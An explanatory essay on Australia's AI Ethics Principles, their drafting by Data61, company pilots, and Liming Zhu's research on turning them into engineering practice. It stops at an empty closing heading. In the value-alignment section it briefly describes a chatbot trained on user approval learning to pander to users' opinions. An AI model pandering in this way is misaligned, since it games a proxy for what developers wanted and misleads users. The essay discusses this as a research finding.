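# Liming Zhu and Australia's AI Ethics Principles

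## How the eight principles were written, and what part Zhu had

Australia's AI Ethics Principles are eight short statements about how organisations should design, build and use artificial intelligence. The Australian Government published them on 7 November 2019 as voluntary guidance for businesses and public bodies, and replaced them with simpler guidance in October 2025. The principles developed from a draft by Data61, the data and digital research arm of the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency.

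Liming Zhu, a software engineering researcher whose later work tried to turn the principles into steps that development teams can take, was a research director at Data61 when the draft came out. CSIRO's *Dr Liming Zhu*, a staff profile, lists Zhu as director of Software and Computational Systems from 2015 to 2025, after nine years at NICTA, a national computing research centre that merged into Data61. UNSW's *Dr Liming Zhu*, an undated staff page, describes Software and Computational Systems as one of four programs at Data61, with more than 200 people working in areas including data platforms, blockchains, legal informatics and cybersecurity. Zhu was therefore a senior figure in the organisation that wrote the draft, but this does not show whether Zhu was involved in writing it.

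### The discussion paper

The federal government set aside money for an AI ethics framework in its 2018–19 budget, and the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science paid Data61 to do the groundwork. The result was a discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework* (2019), which lists eight authors: Dawson and Schleiger as joint first authors, then Horton, McLaughlin, Robinson, Quezada, Scowcroft and Hajkowicz. CSIRO (2019) announced the public consultation on 5 April. At the same time, Schleiger and Hajkowicz (2019) argued to general readers in *Artificial intelligence in Australia needs to get ethical* that building AI "for a fairer go" would protect rights and give the country a competitive edge.

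A steering committee from industry, government and community organisations guided the research. The authors also ran workshops in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth for 91 invited people, of whom 62% came from industry, 22% from universities and 16% from government. After a presentation on AI and the planned framework, participants at each workshop discussed what Australia could gain from AI and how to limit the risks. Some warned that too much regulation would deprive Australia of a leading role. The authors took a similar view in the paper, rejecting both over-regulation and a laissez-faire approach and describing the principles as a guide only.

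Dawson and colleagues left out military uses and AI of human-like generality, which they did not expect by 2030. They worked mostly from cases and spent little time on moral theory. In one case, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with a program that tracked their students' test scores over time, and dismissed those who rated badly. The teachers' union went to court. The vendor treated the algorithm as proprietary, so nobody outside could check a rating, and the judge observed that ratings might be wrong because of data-entry mistakes. The district settled and stopped using the program. Dawson and colleagues listed the case under fairness, transparency, contestability (the ability of affected people to challenge a system) and accountability.

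Their other big American case was COMPAS, a tool that many US courts consult on sentencing and probation. It uses the answers to 137 questions to score the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk rating and then not reoffend. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race.

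Both can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose the tool labels 75 of 100 people high-risk in one group and 25 of 100 in another. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low-risk. The same label therefore goes with the same chance of reoffending in both groups, which was Northpointe's test. ProPublica's complaint was about the gap in false-alarm rates, the share of people who never reoffend but are labelled high-risk. That rate is 60% in the first group (30 of 50 people) and 14% in the second (10 of 70).

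Dawson and colleagues rightly concluded that some measures of fairness contradict each other and that designers will sometimes have to choose between them. But their draft fairness principle bans unfair discrimination outright and gives no guidance on which measure to use. The companies that later tried out the principles ran into this problem.

The authors wrote that "goals alone are not enough", so they added a toolkit of nine measures to the principles. Before a system goes live, an organisation can assess its likely impacts, grade its risks, have specialists review it and consult the people it will affect. Afterwards, the organisation can monitor it for accuracy and fairness and give people a way to appeal. The remaining three measures (best-practice guidelines, industry standards with training, and collaboration between business and universities) are more for an industry or a government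 than for a single team.

The toolkit's most concrete part is a sample risk grid. A team rates how likely a harm is, from "rare" to "almost certain", and how bad it would be, from "insignificant" to "critical", then reads off a risk level from low to extreme. A high level calls for measures including external review, legal advice and a detailed appeals plan. The only entry for an extreme level is "unacceptable risk". A system is rated critical on contestability if people can neither opt out nor change the outcome. A critical consequence is an extreme risk at any likelihood above "rare", so anyone who applied the grid seriously would have had trouble approving a program like Houston's. Most of the toolkit is much less specific. It describes what other bodies had tried, such as impact assessments from the AI Now Institute in New York or IBM's software for spotting bias, and leaves readers to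 work out the engineering.

### Zhu and the draft

Zhu's name appears nowhere in the discussion paper. Zhu is not among its eight authors or the four reviewers they thank by name: Toby Walsh, Lyria Bennett Moses, Julian Savulescu and Cecilia Etulain. The authors also thank their steering committee and "many researchers from CSIRO, Data61 and universities" without naming them, so Zhu could have attended a meeting or commented on a chapter. But Zhu's CSIRO profile lists contributions to Australia's voluntary AI safety standard, to assurance guidance and to guidance on labelling AI-generated content, and does not list the 2019 framework.

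These documents record no contribution by Zhu to the writing of the principles, and his job title is not enough to infer one. He ran a program in software and computational systems, while Hajkowicz, the corresponding author, worked in strategy and foresight. Zhu's documented work on the principles comes later, in a 2021 book chapter and the research around it.

### From draft to final text

The government's final list also had eight principles, but not the same eight as the draft. The table pairs each final principle with the closest principle in the draft, though the pairings are approximate.

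| Final principle, November 2019 | What it asks for | Nearest draft principle, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | Systems benefit individuals, society and the environment | Generates net-benefits: benefits to people exceed the costs |
| Human-centred values | Systems respect human rights, diversity and individual autonomy | No direct equivalent |
| Fairness | Systems are inclusive and accessible, and do not discriminate unfairly | Fairness: no unfair discrimination, with special care over training data |
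| Privacy protection and security | Systems uphold privacy rights and keep data secure | Privacy protection: private data stays confidential, and breaches do not happen |
| Reliability and safety | Systems work reliably and as intended | Do no harm: no design to harm or deceive, and as few bad outcomes as possible |
| Transparency and explainability | People know when AI significantly affects them, and can find out when they are dealing with it | Transparency and explainability: people know when an algorithm affects them and what information it uses |
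| Contestability | People can challenge a system that has a significant impact | Contestability: an affected person can challenge the algorithm |
| Accountability | Those responsible for each phase are identifiable and answerable, and humans can oversee the system | Accountability: those who create and deploy an algorithm are identifiable and answerable |
| No equivalent | | Regulatory and legal compliance: systems obey all relevant law |

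Information Age, the magazine of Australia's professional body for computing, noted at the time that the April draft had been more direct than the final version about net benefits, harm and compliance. Seven of the draft's eight principles use "must", while all eight final principles use "should".

Losing the legal compliance principle probably mattered least, because the law binds companies anyway and a voluntary promise to obey it adds little. The minister's announcement, *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), describes the principles as voluntary and additional to existing obligations. Losing the net-benefits test is more serious. The draft required someone to weigh benefits against costs and show that the benefits were greater. The department's fuller explanation, *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), tells organisations to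 account for good and bad effects but does not require the good to outweigh the bad.

Parts of "Do no harm" went into other principles. The department's explanation of human-centred values lists deception, unfair manipulation and unjustified surveillance as threats to autonomy. Under reliability and safety, it rules out unreasonable safety risks and calls for precautions in proportion to the danger. This is a weaker standard than doing no harm, but a hospital or a carmaker could meet it. The final text goes further than the draft in other places, adding accessibility, the environment and human oversight to the wording of the principles themselves.

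The contestability principle determines who can complain and about what, so small changes to its wording matter. Dawson and colleagues worded it in two ways. Their executive summary let a person challenge an algorithm whenever it "impacts" them, but their framework chapter required it to "significantly" impact them. The government kept the narrower version. It also changed an "efficient" process to a "timely" one, and widened the impacts that count from those on a person to those on a "person, community, group or environment". The text that Computerworld's *Banks, Telstra and Microsoft sign up for AI ethics 'trial'* printed in November 2019 lets people challenge the "use or output" of a system. By August 2021 "output" had become "outcomes". For a Houston teacher, the output would be the rating and the outcome would be the dismissal, so the later word is closer to what people want to challenge.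 The department leaves the meaning of "significant" to the context, but says that for a challenge to work, people need enough access to the information an algorithm had and the inferences it drew.

### What the critics wanted

The consultation ran until 31 May 2019. Its seven questions included whether the principles were the right ones and whether the toolkit would help people apply them. According to CMO's *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial*, the consultation drew 130 written responses, and respondents largely supported an approach based on principles but wanted flexibility, stronger security, practical guidance and possibly regulation.

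Some responses were warm. ATSE, the national academy of technology and engineering, called the paper "an excellent piece of work". The University of Melbourne's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) opens with a welcome and support for the attempt to weigh risks alongside opportunities. Caetano and Simpson-Young (2019), in *Gradient Institute's submission to the public consultation*, were enthusiastic from the first page, but Data61 had helped to launch their institute, together with the insurer IAG and the University of Sydney, as iTnews reported in *IAG teams up with Data61, USyd over AI ethics institute*.

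Roger Clarke, a long-standing Australian writer on privacy and information technology, was much harsher. He reported that many advocates and researchers were highly critical of the paper, and made three objections of his own: the analysis of threats and risks was inadequate, the core principles were very limited in scope, and the authors had failed to face up to the need for regulation. The final text partly met the complaint about scope by adding human rights, autonomy, reliability and security. It has no new analysis of threats, and it did not meet his objection about regulation, since the principles stayed voluntary and the one about obeying the law was removed.

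Carolyn McKay of the University of Sydney, writing about criminal justice, argued that a principle of legitimacy was missing. In her view, people obey courts voluntarily because they accept the courts' moral authority, and a sentencing algorithm could damage that acceptance even if it were accurate and fair. The final list included no such principle. The closest is a line in the department's explanation of contestability, which calls for effective oversight and appropriate human judgment in decisions that significantly affect rights. That would help a defendant contest a score, but it does not address McKay's question of whether a court should use one at all.

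The Communications Alliance, a telecommunications industry group, had more success. Computerworld reported that it had asked for a separate principle on security, and the government added "security" to the title of the privacy principle. That principle's explanation includes vulnerabilities, resistance to attack and possible abuse of a system, which is most of what a separate principle would have covered.

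### The company trials

When the government released the principles, it named five companies that had agreed to test them: the banks NAB and Commonwealth Bank, the telecommunications company Telstra, Microsoft, and a smaller firm, Flamingo AI. By July 2021, Commonwealth Bank (2021) had described itself as one of six participants. According to Gradient Institute's *IAG sponsors 2nd edition of Responsible AI Index*, IAG took part in 2020–21, which makes six if all of the original five stayed.

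In the pilot, Commonwealth Bank looked at Bill Sense, an app feature that uses AI to help customers see which bills are coming. IAG used a model that predicts early in a car insurance claim whether the car is a write-off. According to *Predictive Total Loss*, this can otherwise take considerable time to settle. Telstra developed a new internal policy from the pilot. iTnews' *Telstra creates standards to govern AI buying, use* reported that the company had written ethical standards for the AI it buys as well as the AI it builds, and was reviewing its arrangements with suppliers.

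Commonwealth Bank's *Making AI fit for purpose* (2021) gives the fullest list of difficulties. Companies that bought AI accepted that they could not outsource their accountability, but they depended on the vendor to tell them how a model reached its decisions, what data had trained it and where it would stop working well. Companies that sold AI found that its ethical effects appeared after the sale, when somebody else controlled the system. The accountability principle assigns responsibility to the people in charge of each phase of a system's life. The pilot suggests that this is hard to apply when different firms run the phases and only one of them has the knowledge. Participants also found some principles harder to put into practice than others. The bank's example is fairness, which is hard to judge and measure.

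This is thin evidence, because the companies volunteered, they mostly chose systems they were happy to talk about, and the list comes from a participant with a reputation to protect. But CEDA, a business-backed policy institute, held workshops with its member organisations in late 2021 and early 2022 and judged the problems broadly consistent with the pilot's. 88% of participants rated trust and consumer confidence in AI as a high priority for the future, and 12% said it was a priority now. CEDA's participants were also self-selected, probably from organisations that cared more than most. Even they reported that high-level principles were easy to agree on, and that many organisations had neither the tools nor the skills to work out what those principles meant for an ordinary business decision.

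## Reading the principles as software requirements

*AI and Ethics*, a 2021 book chapter by Zhu, Xu and colleagues, addresses this gap between agreement and practice. It covers how to operationalise the principles, that is, turn them into steps a team can carry out and check. Zhu was the first of the five authors, all of whom worked at Data61.

### Why principles and algorithms fall short

By then companies, research institutes and public bodies had issued nearly a hundred sets of AI principles, and the authors treat Australia's as representative enough of the rest. They draw much of their explanation of why such principles are hard to apply from Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, who compared AI development with medicine in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe patients duties that the profession and the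 law enforce. They also have a long professional history and tested ways of turning principles into everyday rules. AI developers have little of this. Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements people derive from it, so each requirement needs its own argument. ProPublica and Northpointe, for example, could both have endorsed fairness while disagreeing about what it required.

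Other researchers had gone straight to algorithms with provable properties. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. Such methods work only for what a formula can express, which includes parts of privacy and fairness but little else on the list. Zhu and colleagues also complain that the algorithms are hard to explain to people without much mathematics and have little connection with how teams design software or organisations make decisions. In their view, researchers had put too much effort into proving properties of the finished product and had neglected how people develop it.

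The problem persisted after the chapter was published. InnovationAus' *Data61 puts AI ethics into practice* reported a 2023 talk in which Jon Whittle, director of Data61 and a co-author of the chapter, said the principles were "actually quite difficult to operationalise into practice".

### Why nobody can write down all the goals

An ordinary program follows instructions, whereas an AI system works out for itself how to reach an objective, adapts to changes and interacts with people and other systems. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it is "impossible (not simply hard)" to fully specify its goals, constraints and unwanted side effects. The system then pursues the objective it has, even where that differs from what people wanted. Researchers call this the value alignment problem.

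The paper derives the impossibility from the definition of AI, but the definition alone does not establish it. A chess program chooses its own moves, yet its goal and rules fit on a page. The difficulty comes from the setting in which a system is used. A sentencing score or a crop forecast affects people in ways its designers cannot list in advance, and those people want different things.

Later research supports the conclusion for systems of that sort. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, reports "fundamental limitations" to specification, whether a system serves one person or many. In one of its examples, developers train a chatbot to give answers that users approve of. The chatbot can learn to pander to each user's opinions, because approval was only a stand-in for what the developers wanted.

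If nobody can specify everything beforehand, no check before release can be enough. Zhu and colleagues therefore want teams to keep validating and monitoring a system once it is in use, and stakeholders to help set the level of impact that triggers a check. That would give a working meaning to "significant", which the department had left to depend on context. But monitoring is still immature. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the American standards agency NIST. They found agreement that monitoring is necessary but few validated methods for doing it.

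### Trust and trustworthiness

People who talk about "trusted AI" often confuse trustworthiness with trust. The chapter takes its definition from the political scientist Paul Bauer, who defined trustworthiness in an early version of *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness* (2014) as the objective probability that someone or something will behave as the truster prefers. Trust is the truster's subjective estimate of that probability, made before the behaviour happens.

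In Bauer's example, Peter lends John 20 euros. If John repays such loans nine times in ten but Peter puts the chance at six in ten, John's trustworthiness is 0.9 and Peter's trust is 0.6, so Peter trusts John too little. If John repaid only three times in ten, Peter would be trusting him too much. Zhu and colleagues put an AI system in John's place, and the preferred behaviour can be getting the answer right, but also keeping data private or explaining a decision.

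The authors use a threshold to answer the objection that people either trust something or they don't. Peter lends the money if his estimate is above, say, 0.8, and otherwise keeps it. Bauer also points out that nobody can measure trustworthiness until the trustee has acted, though people may try to predict it. Any evidence from before release is therefore a forecast, which is another reason for monitoring.

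A person may misjudge a system's trustworthiness because of earlier experiences, difficulty with numbers or a limited view of how the system behaves. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the evidence to the audience. An AI specialist can examine an algorithm, but most members of the public would do better to have a third party examine it for them. Citing Australian research on attitudes to AI, they write that a system's own characteristics play only a minor part in trust, which also depends on regulation, worries about jobs and familiarity with AI. If so, even large improvements to a system may do little to change how much people trust it.

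The paper's stated aim is to make trust accurate, but it also discusses gaining and improving trust, and it opens by calling public trust the key to successful innovation. These aims conflict when people already trust a system too much. Making their trust accurate then requires evidence that lowers it, and the paper says little about how to provide that evidence.

In *Connecting principles and practice* (2023), Zhu instead calls trust "an evidence-based expectation" that people and systems will behave as they should. The 2021 definition is more useful for finding misplaced trust because it also includes trust without evidence.

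### Two ways of sorting the principles

Software engineers distinguish functional requirements, which state what a system does, such as billing a customer, from non-functional requirements, which state how well it does it and cover qualities such as speed and security. Zhu and colleagues first sort the principles into two groups. They treat wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, and reliability and safety as software qualities. They treat transparency, contestability and accountability as governance, because these give people reason to have confidence in a system and require particular functions, such as a way to challenge a decision.

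Later, the chapter sorts the principles into three groups. Fairness, privacy and reliability are still qualities and the last three principles are still governance, but wellbeing and human-centred values are now functional requirements. The chapter refers back to its first sorting as if it had been the same, and does not explain the change. It concedes that it is hard to show whether a system adequately meets the principles of wellbeing and human-centred values, and suggests that teams may need extra measures to reduce the risk.

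I read in this no mere slip of editing.

Wellbeing and human-centred values fit neither category well. A team can judge reliability by counting failures, but it has no accepted scale for measuring wellbeing as a quality and no agreed list of features that would deliver it as a function. An app could pass every accessibility test and still leave its users worse off. In *What is responsible AI anyway*, Whittle tells organisations to ask whether their definition of responsible AI is "specific enough to be falsifiable". The chapter gives no such definition for these two principles, and in 2026 Rao and colleagues still listed metrics for benefits to people among the open problems.

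### Product and process mechanisms

Zhu and colleagues divide the practical measures into product mechanisms, which a team builds into the system, and process mechanisms, which people carry out while they develop and run it. For fairness, a product mechanism is a learning algorithm that takes a chosen fairness measure into account, and a process mechanism is a procedure for choosing between conflicting measures. The COMPAS dispute called for such a procedure because better code could not settle which complaint mattered more.

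For contestability, the product mechanism is a feature that lets a human step in before or after the system makes a decision. The process mechanism is a defined way of handling challenges, with staff assigned to it. In Houston, the feature might have let an official correct a teacher's rating, and the process might have been an appeals panel. Both mechanisms are necessary, because the panel must be able to change a rating and someone must have the job of using the correction feature.

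The chapter advises teams to rely more on product mechanisms where they can define and measure a principle, and more on process where they cannot. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest principles with the weakest evidence, since a team can consult everyone and still build something harmful. Zhu's 2023 article warns that checklists can create "a false sense of progress" unless rigorous practices back them. For six of the eight principles, the chapter's list of process mechanisms includes roles, organisational culture and "ceremonies" (a software team's regular meetings), with little detail on what those roles or meetings should involve.

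### The crop yield project

The chapter's one worked example is a project to predict crop yields. A research organisation combined commercial satellite data with data from farms, most of them owned by individual farmers, to improve a prediction model in an existing commercial product. Some farmers contributed data and some used the predictions, including farmers in regions very different from those the data came from.

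The team used federated learning, a way to train one shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. *Architectural Patterns for the Design of Federated Learning Systems* (Lo, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which Zhu co-wrote, explains it with the example of a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. The keyboard's maker sends a first model to many phones. Each phone trains the model on its owner's typing and sends back only the changes. A central server combines the changes into a new version and sends it out, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

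A common way to combine the results is to average them, giving more weight to participants with more data. If a farm with 300 records gets 0.4 for a number in the model and a farm with 100 records gets 0.8, the combined value is 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues say they chose federated learning to deal with data ownership and with the differences between farms. It clearly helps with ownership, but Lo and colleagues list such differences as a problem for federated learning, because a shared model may be inaccurate when participants' data vary widely and the usual remedy of pooling and shuffling the data is unavailable. The chapter has no accuracy figures that show how well the crop model handled these differences.

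Privacy got the most thorough treatment. The team kept farm data on local servers and encrypted the model updates. The farmers found these techniques hard to understand. According to Zhu and colleagues, the farmers accepted the system because they already trusted the team and had heard that their data never left the local server and that the encryption was strong. They had very little trust in any third party that might use the data. Their trust in the team may have been well placed, but it rested more on reputation than on evidence they could assess.

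To address fairness, the team separated the data by crop (wheat or barley) and by location during preparation, and looked for hidden variables that might stand in for sensitive ones. Two members built fairness-aware models in parallel as a process check. The team used farming terms that the farmers would recognise, but did not explicitly explain the fairness issues to them. The paper does not specify which measure of fairness the team chose.

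For transparency, the team gave stakeholders access to its data, code and models as far as confidentiality allowed, although farmers could not evaluate them directly. It kept a register of participating farmers and their paddocks, and recorded which local models had gone into each shared version. Lo and colleagues warn that keeping information about participants creates a privacy risk. The team also designed a decentralised replacement for the central server, whose failure could have stopped the whole system. This design relates to reliability and safety, the only principle without its own entry in the account of the project.

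The team did worst on wellbeing and human-centred values. It set wellbeing goals in general terms, without a metric, and did not look at effects outside the project. It considered possible misuse of the farm data but not of the predictive models. For human-centred values, it relied on usability and accessibility work from the original app and added little beyond what the other principles already covered.

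Under contestability, farmers could withdraw and have their data deleted, and users could ignore a prediction, but the paper describes no procedure for a farmer who wanted to stay and dispute a forecast. Withdrawal was also incomplete, because the team did not immediately update the model it had trained on the farmer's data.

Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, explain that deleted data continues to influence a trained model. The surest way to remove that influence is to retrain without the data, which takes a lot of computation for large models, though probably less for a crop model. Methods that need less computation remove the influence only approximately. Federated learning makes removal harder because the server never has access to the deleted data, and losing a farm with unusual conditions can distort the shared model. Ng and colleagues say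 research on the problem is still at an early stage.

A legal agreement between the farmers and the team governed accountability. Records of data, code and models made it possible to trace what had happened, but the team did not assign accountability to particular roles. Zhu and colleagues say elsewhere that AI projects should do this.

The researchers applied their framework "retrospectively", after the team had made its choices. The project therefore illustrates how the framework can expose gaps, such as the missing wellbeing metric, but does not test whether a team that used it from the start would build a better system. The account of what farmers trusted also comes from the researchers, who report no measurements of trust. They define trust as a probability but leave quantifying it to future research.

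## What engineers reported, and the catalogue of patterns

The crop project covered a single team. Data61 researchers interviewed 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers between February and April 2021 to see how others dealt with the principles. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports the findings and a first list of remedies. Qinghua Lu, Zhu's colleague at Data61, is the first author and Zhu the second author of that paper, the catalogue that grew out of it, and a 2023 book on the same work.

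### The interviews

Ten of the participants worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. Twelve led a team or a group. Each participant received a summary of the eight principles before talking to three interviewers, whose backgrounds were in machine learning, software engineering and AI ethics. The median interview lasted 37 minutes.

| Principle | Interviews in which it came up (of 21) |
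|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 19 |
| Transparency and explainability | 18 |
| Privacy protection and security | 17 |
| Accountability | 13 |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 11 |
| Fairness | 10 |
| Contestability | 8 |
| Human-centred values | 3 |

A principle can have a low count without having been neglected. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper that Zhu co-wrote, explains that each participant first picked the three or four principles that mattered most in their own work, and the interviewers concentrated on those. Someone who models grass growth, for example, has little reason to pick human-centred values. Other principles came up too, since the counts add up to 99, or nearly five per interview.

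Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) used the same interviews for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*. Zhu is not an author, but Schleiger and Hajkowicz, who had worked on the 2019 draft, are. One participant said that values in a project are often implicit, and another thought they mattered less where people had no direct contact with the system. Most of the discussion of human-centred values concerned projects with Indigenous groups. One participant described deliberately biasing a system towards an Indigenous group's way of seeing things, which a team could not have done if it read fairness as treating everyone identically.

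Lu and colleagues drew 13 findings from the interviews, and four of them explain most of what the group did next.

Teams assessed risk once and then forgot about it. One participant described a lengthy privacy assessment that led the team to build in privacy controls. This is good practice, but a system that keeps learning can change until the assessment no longer covers it. Another participant pointed out that a model built on ten-year-old data no longer reflects people's current risk of a disease.

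Teams also left some principles as aspirations that nobody could check. A project leader might tell the team that their work was improving yield forecasts for a species of grass, and people would feel good about the environmental benefit. No one wrote down what benefit to expect or how to tell whether the project had achieved it.

When principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and overrode the other. Medical researchers may restrict their data to one ethnic group because a signal is easier to find in similar people. This restriction improves reliability but reduces fairness. Removing personal details protects privacy but can make a model less accurate. One participant sometimes chose a model that people could understand over one that performed slightly better. Any of these choices may be right, but Lu and colleagues object that developers made them alone, when the people with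 a stake in the system should have the final say on values and risk.

Participants wanted to monitor systems after release but had little guidance. One imagined a tool that would warn clients who were still within a limit but drifting towards it. Participants disagreed about who is responsible after release. One said that whether a system worked in ten years was outside the developers' control, while another said a system's creators were as responsible as the people who decide how to use it. A third had built a system around criteria agreed with a client, but the client ignored its recommendations and decided on other grounds, which monitoring the model alone would not reveal.

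All this evidence comes from one organisation, which also employed the researchers. The participants volunteered or joined on a colleague's recommendation. Lu and colleagues reply that the interviewers had no earlier contact with the participants, that interviews continued until they produced nothing new, and that CSIRO's teams work in many fields for many customers. The researchers believe the study generalises to most teams that develop AI systems.

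Interviewing until nothing new turns up suggests good coverage of CSIRO, but I think it is weak evidence about a bank or a hospital. Most participants were researchers who focused on models, so they had less reason than a bank's engineers to plan for years of operation. Sanderson and colleagues claim only that the interviews can be relevant to many teams, which is easier to defend than a broader claim. The company pilots lend some support, since their participants also found fairness hard to measure.

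### From findings to patterns

Software engineers have long recorded good solutions as patterns, each describing a recurring problem, its context and a reusable solution. Lu and colleagues designed a template for patterns that serve the AI principles. Each entry records who should use the pattern, whom it affects, when in a system's life it applies and how relevant it is to each of the eight principles. It also lists benefits, drawbacks and "known uses", which are existing products or projects that do something similar, and whether the pattern is meant to improve trustworthiness or trust.

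In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) assembled a fuller collection by reviewing what other people had tried. They took search terms from Australia's eight principles, such as "contestability" and "contestable", and combined them with words for AI and for solutions. They searched five academic search engines and the first ten pages of Google results, up to July 2022, and excluded work that discussed only principles or only algorithms. That left 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners. They counted each company once, so 13 Microsoft tools made one item. They wrote up each reusable solution they found as a pattern. For example, several papers used federated learning, the technique from the crop project, to protect privacy, so it became a pattern called "federated learner".

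The catalogue has three groups. Governance patterns are for regulators, executives and team leaders, and include certification, ethics committees and diverse teams. Process patterns guide developers from requirements to operation. Product patterns are parts of the system, such as an "ethical black box" that, like a flight recorder, records what an AI system did before an accident. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives a total of 63 patterns: 24 for governance, 17 for process and 22 for products. Governance, the largest group, was not a separate group in Zhu's 2021 chapter, which had only process and product mechanisms.

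The pattern for verifiable requirements is a direct response to the interviews. Under this pattern, a team gives every ethical requirement a test that a person or machine can apply later, and revises or removes any requirement that nobody can test. The chatbot paper, which has co-authors at the bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian, includes an example in which an Indigenous customer wants answers in both English and an Indigenous language. The team turns this into a requirement that every response come with language options, including an Indigenous one.

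A tester can check that, but the check would not reveal a bad translation or advice that didn't help the customer. The instruction to remove untestable requirements is also risky. Lu and colleagues concede that human-centred values may be hard to validate in numbers, so a team that followed the instruction strictly could delete the requirements for the principle that engineers already discussed least.

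### One pattern in full: the AI mode switcher

CSIRO's online catalogue includes the *AI Mode Switcher*, which is based on the idea that AI systems should support people's capacity to decide for themselves. It is a switch that lets users or operators turn the AI on and off when they need to, so that the choice isn't fixed in the design.

The AI's decisions can take effect automatically, or an expert can approve or override each one first. The rest of the system keeps working when the AI is switched off. Designers can add a guard that keeps the AI from running outside the conditions it was built for, a fallback that returns the system to its state before a bad decision, and a channel for complaints. If Houston's program had needed an expert's approval each time, its ratings of teachers would have been only suggestions.

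The entry lists greater trust, contestability and autonomy as benefits. The drawbacks are that performance depends on the quality of the rest of the system once the AI is off, and that switching it on and off may hurt performance in a system that has to react in real time or close to it.

The known uses are Tesla's Autopilot, Waymo's self-driving cars with human safety drivers, and a Baidu minibus whose attendant can take over by braking. All three vehicles must react in real time. The entry lists this requirement as a potential problem but does not explain how the makers deal with it.

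The entry also omits some obvious ways to fail. One engineer interviewed in 2021 asked what happens when a drone's remote pilot flicks the switch and the drone does not respond, perhaps because the radio link is down. The drawbacks listed in the entry do not include a switch that fails or a tired reviewer who approves everything. A fallback can restore a database, but it cannot undo a wrong turn into traffic. The 2021 list did include unclear responsibility as a limit, but this is missing from the current entry.

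The software bill of materials addresses a different problem, which companies in the government's pilot had faced when buying AI from vendors. According to CSIRO's *RAI Bill of Materials*, it lists every component of a system with its version, supplier and dependencies, along with who compiled the list and when. Keeping it current costs money, and its accuracy depends on the tool that produces it. But the buyers had questions about the model itself, which they can't answer from the list unless the vendor attaches documents about the model and its data, as the catalogue paper suggests. The known uses are tools and standards for tracking software components, mostly for security, so they provide little evidence about ethics.

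### Zhu's case against checklists

In a 2023 article for CEDA, Zhu argues for patterns to an audience of executives and board members. A governance question that seems concrete to a board is abstract to an engineer, who needs technical guidance. A policy unit sets a rule, engineers implement it, and the policy unit then checks compliance. Zhu worries that groups working separately will duplicate effort and miss the gaps between them. In his view, a pattern records its costs, its drawbacks and the situations it suits, and connects to other patterns, whereas a checklist may record only that someone marked an item as done.

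The contrast is less sharp in practice. Zhu's examples of checklist-based approaches that can mislead are model cards and data sheets, which are standard forms for describing a model or a dataset. The catalogue paper lists both as known uses of the pattern "continuous documentation using templates" and gives no drawbacks for that pattern. If the same form can be either falsely reassuring or a best practice, the difference must lie in how carefully a team fills it in and whether anyone acts on it.

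Zhu's strongest argument is about scale. People who issue debt-collection letters by hand work slowly, which limits the harm they can do. An automated system may make fewer mistakes per letter but still hurt more people because it sends more letters.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose staff send 10,000 letters a year and 5% go to people who owe nothing, so 500 people are wrongly pursued. An automated system sends 500,000 letters and gets only 1% wrong, which is a fifth of the old error rate, but it wrongly pursues 5,000 people, ten times as many. To keep the number at 500, the system would need an error rate of 0.1%. An office that can handle 1,000 disputes a year could have dealt with everyone wrongly pursued before, but now could deal with only a fifth of them.

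The argument depends on automation increasing the number of letters. If staff would have sent the same 500,000 letters by hand, automation would wrongly affect 20,000 fewer people. The argument also supports counting total harm more than it supports choosing patterns, since a checklist could include a question about how many people a system will wrongly affect.

### When principles conflict

Lu and colleagues wanted developers to stop working alone when settling conflicts between principles, but the catalogue paper offers little on how to settle them. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, including Lu but not Zhu, addressed this question in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024).

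They compare five approaches. The crudest is to pick the dominant concern and put it ahead of the others, which is roughly what the interviewed engineers had been doing. A second gives up part of one principle to reduce a risk, then adds safeguards to limit the damage. The third maps each design option's effects before anyone builds the system. They give the example of a bank that identifies customers by voice. Adding face images raises accuracy by 10% but reduces privacy, while a more complex model raises it by 5% but is harder to explain.

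A fourth approach scores each option on every concern, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. In an invented example, voice alone scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.9 for privacy, while voice with face scores 0.9 and 0.4. With equal weights, voice alone wins by 0.75 to 0.65. If the bank gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and privacy 0.3, voice with face wins by 0.75 to 0.69. Because changing the weights can change the winner, the dispute moves to who sets them.

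The last approach comes from medical ethics. It allows one principle to override another only under certain conditions, including that no morally better alternative exists, the infringement is as small as possible, and everyone affected is treated impartially. Two careful teams could still reach opposite answers. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that no single approach suits every organisation. They recommend looking for conflicts early, deciding on priorities, and recording the choice and the reasons for it. Such a record would not have told the makers of COMPAS which measure of fairness to use, but defendants' lawyers could have used it to challenge the choice.

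### Do the patterns work?

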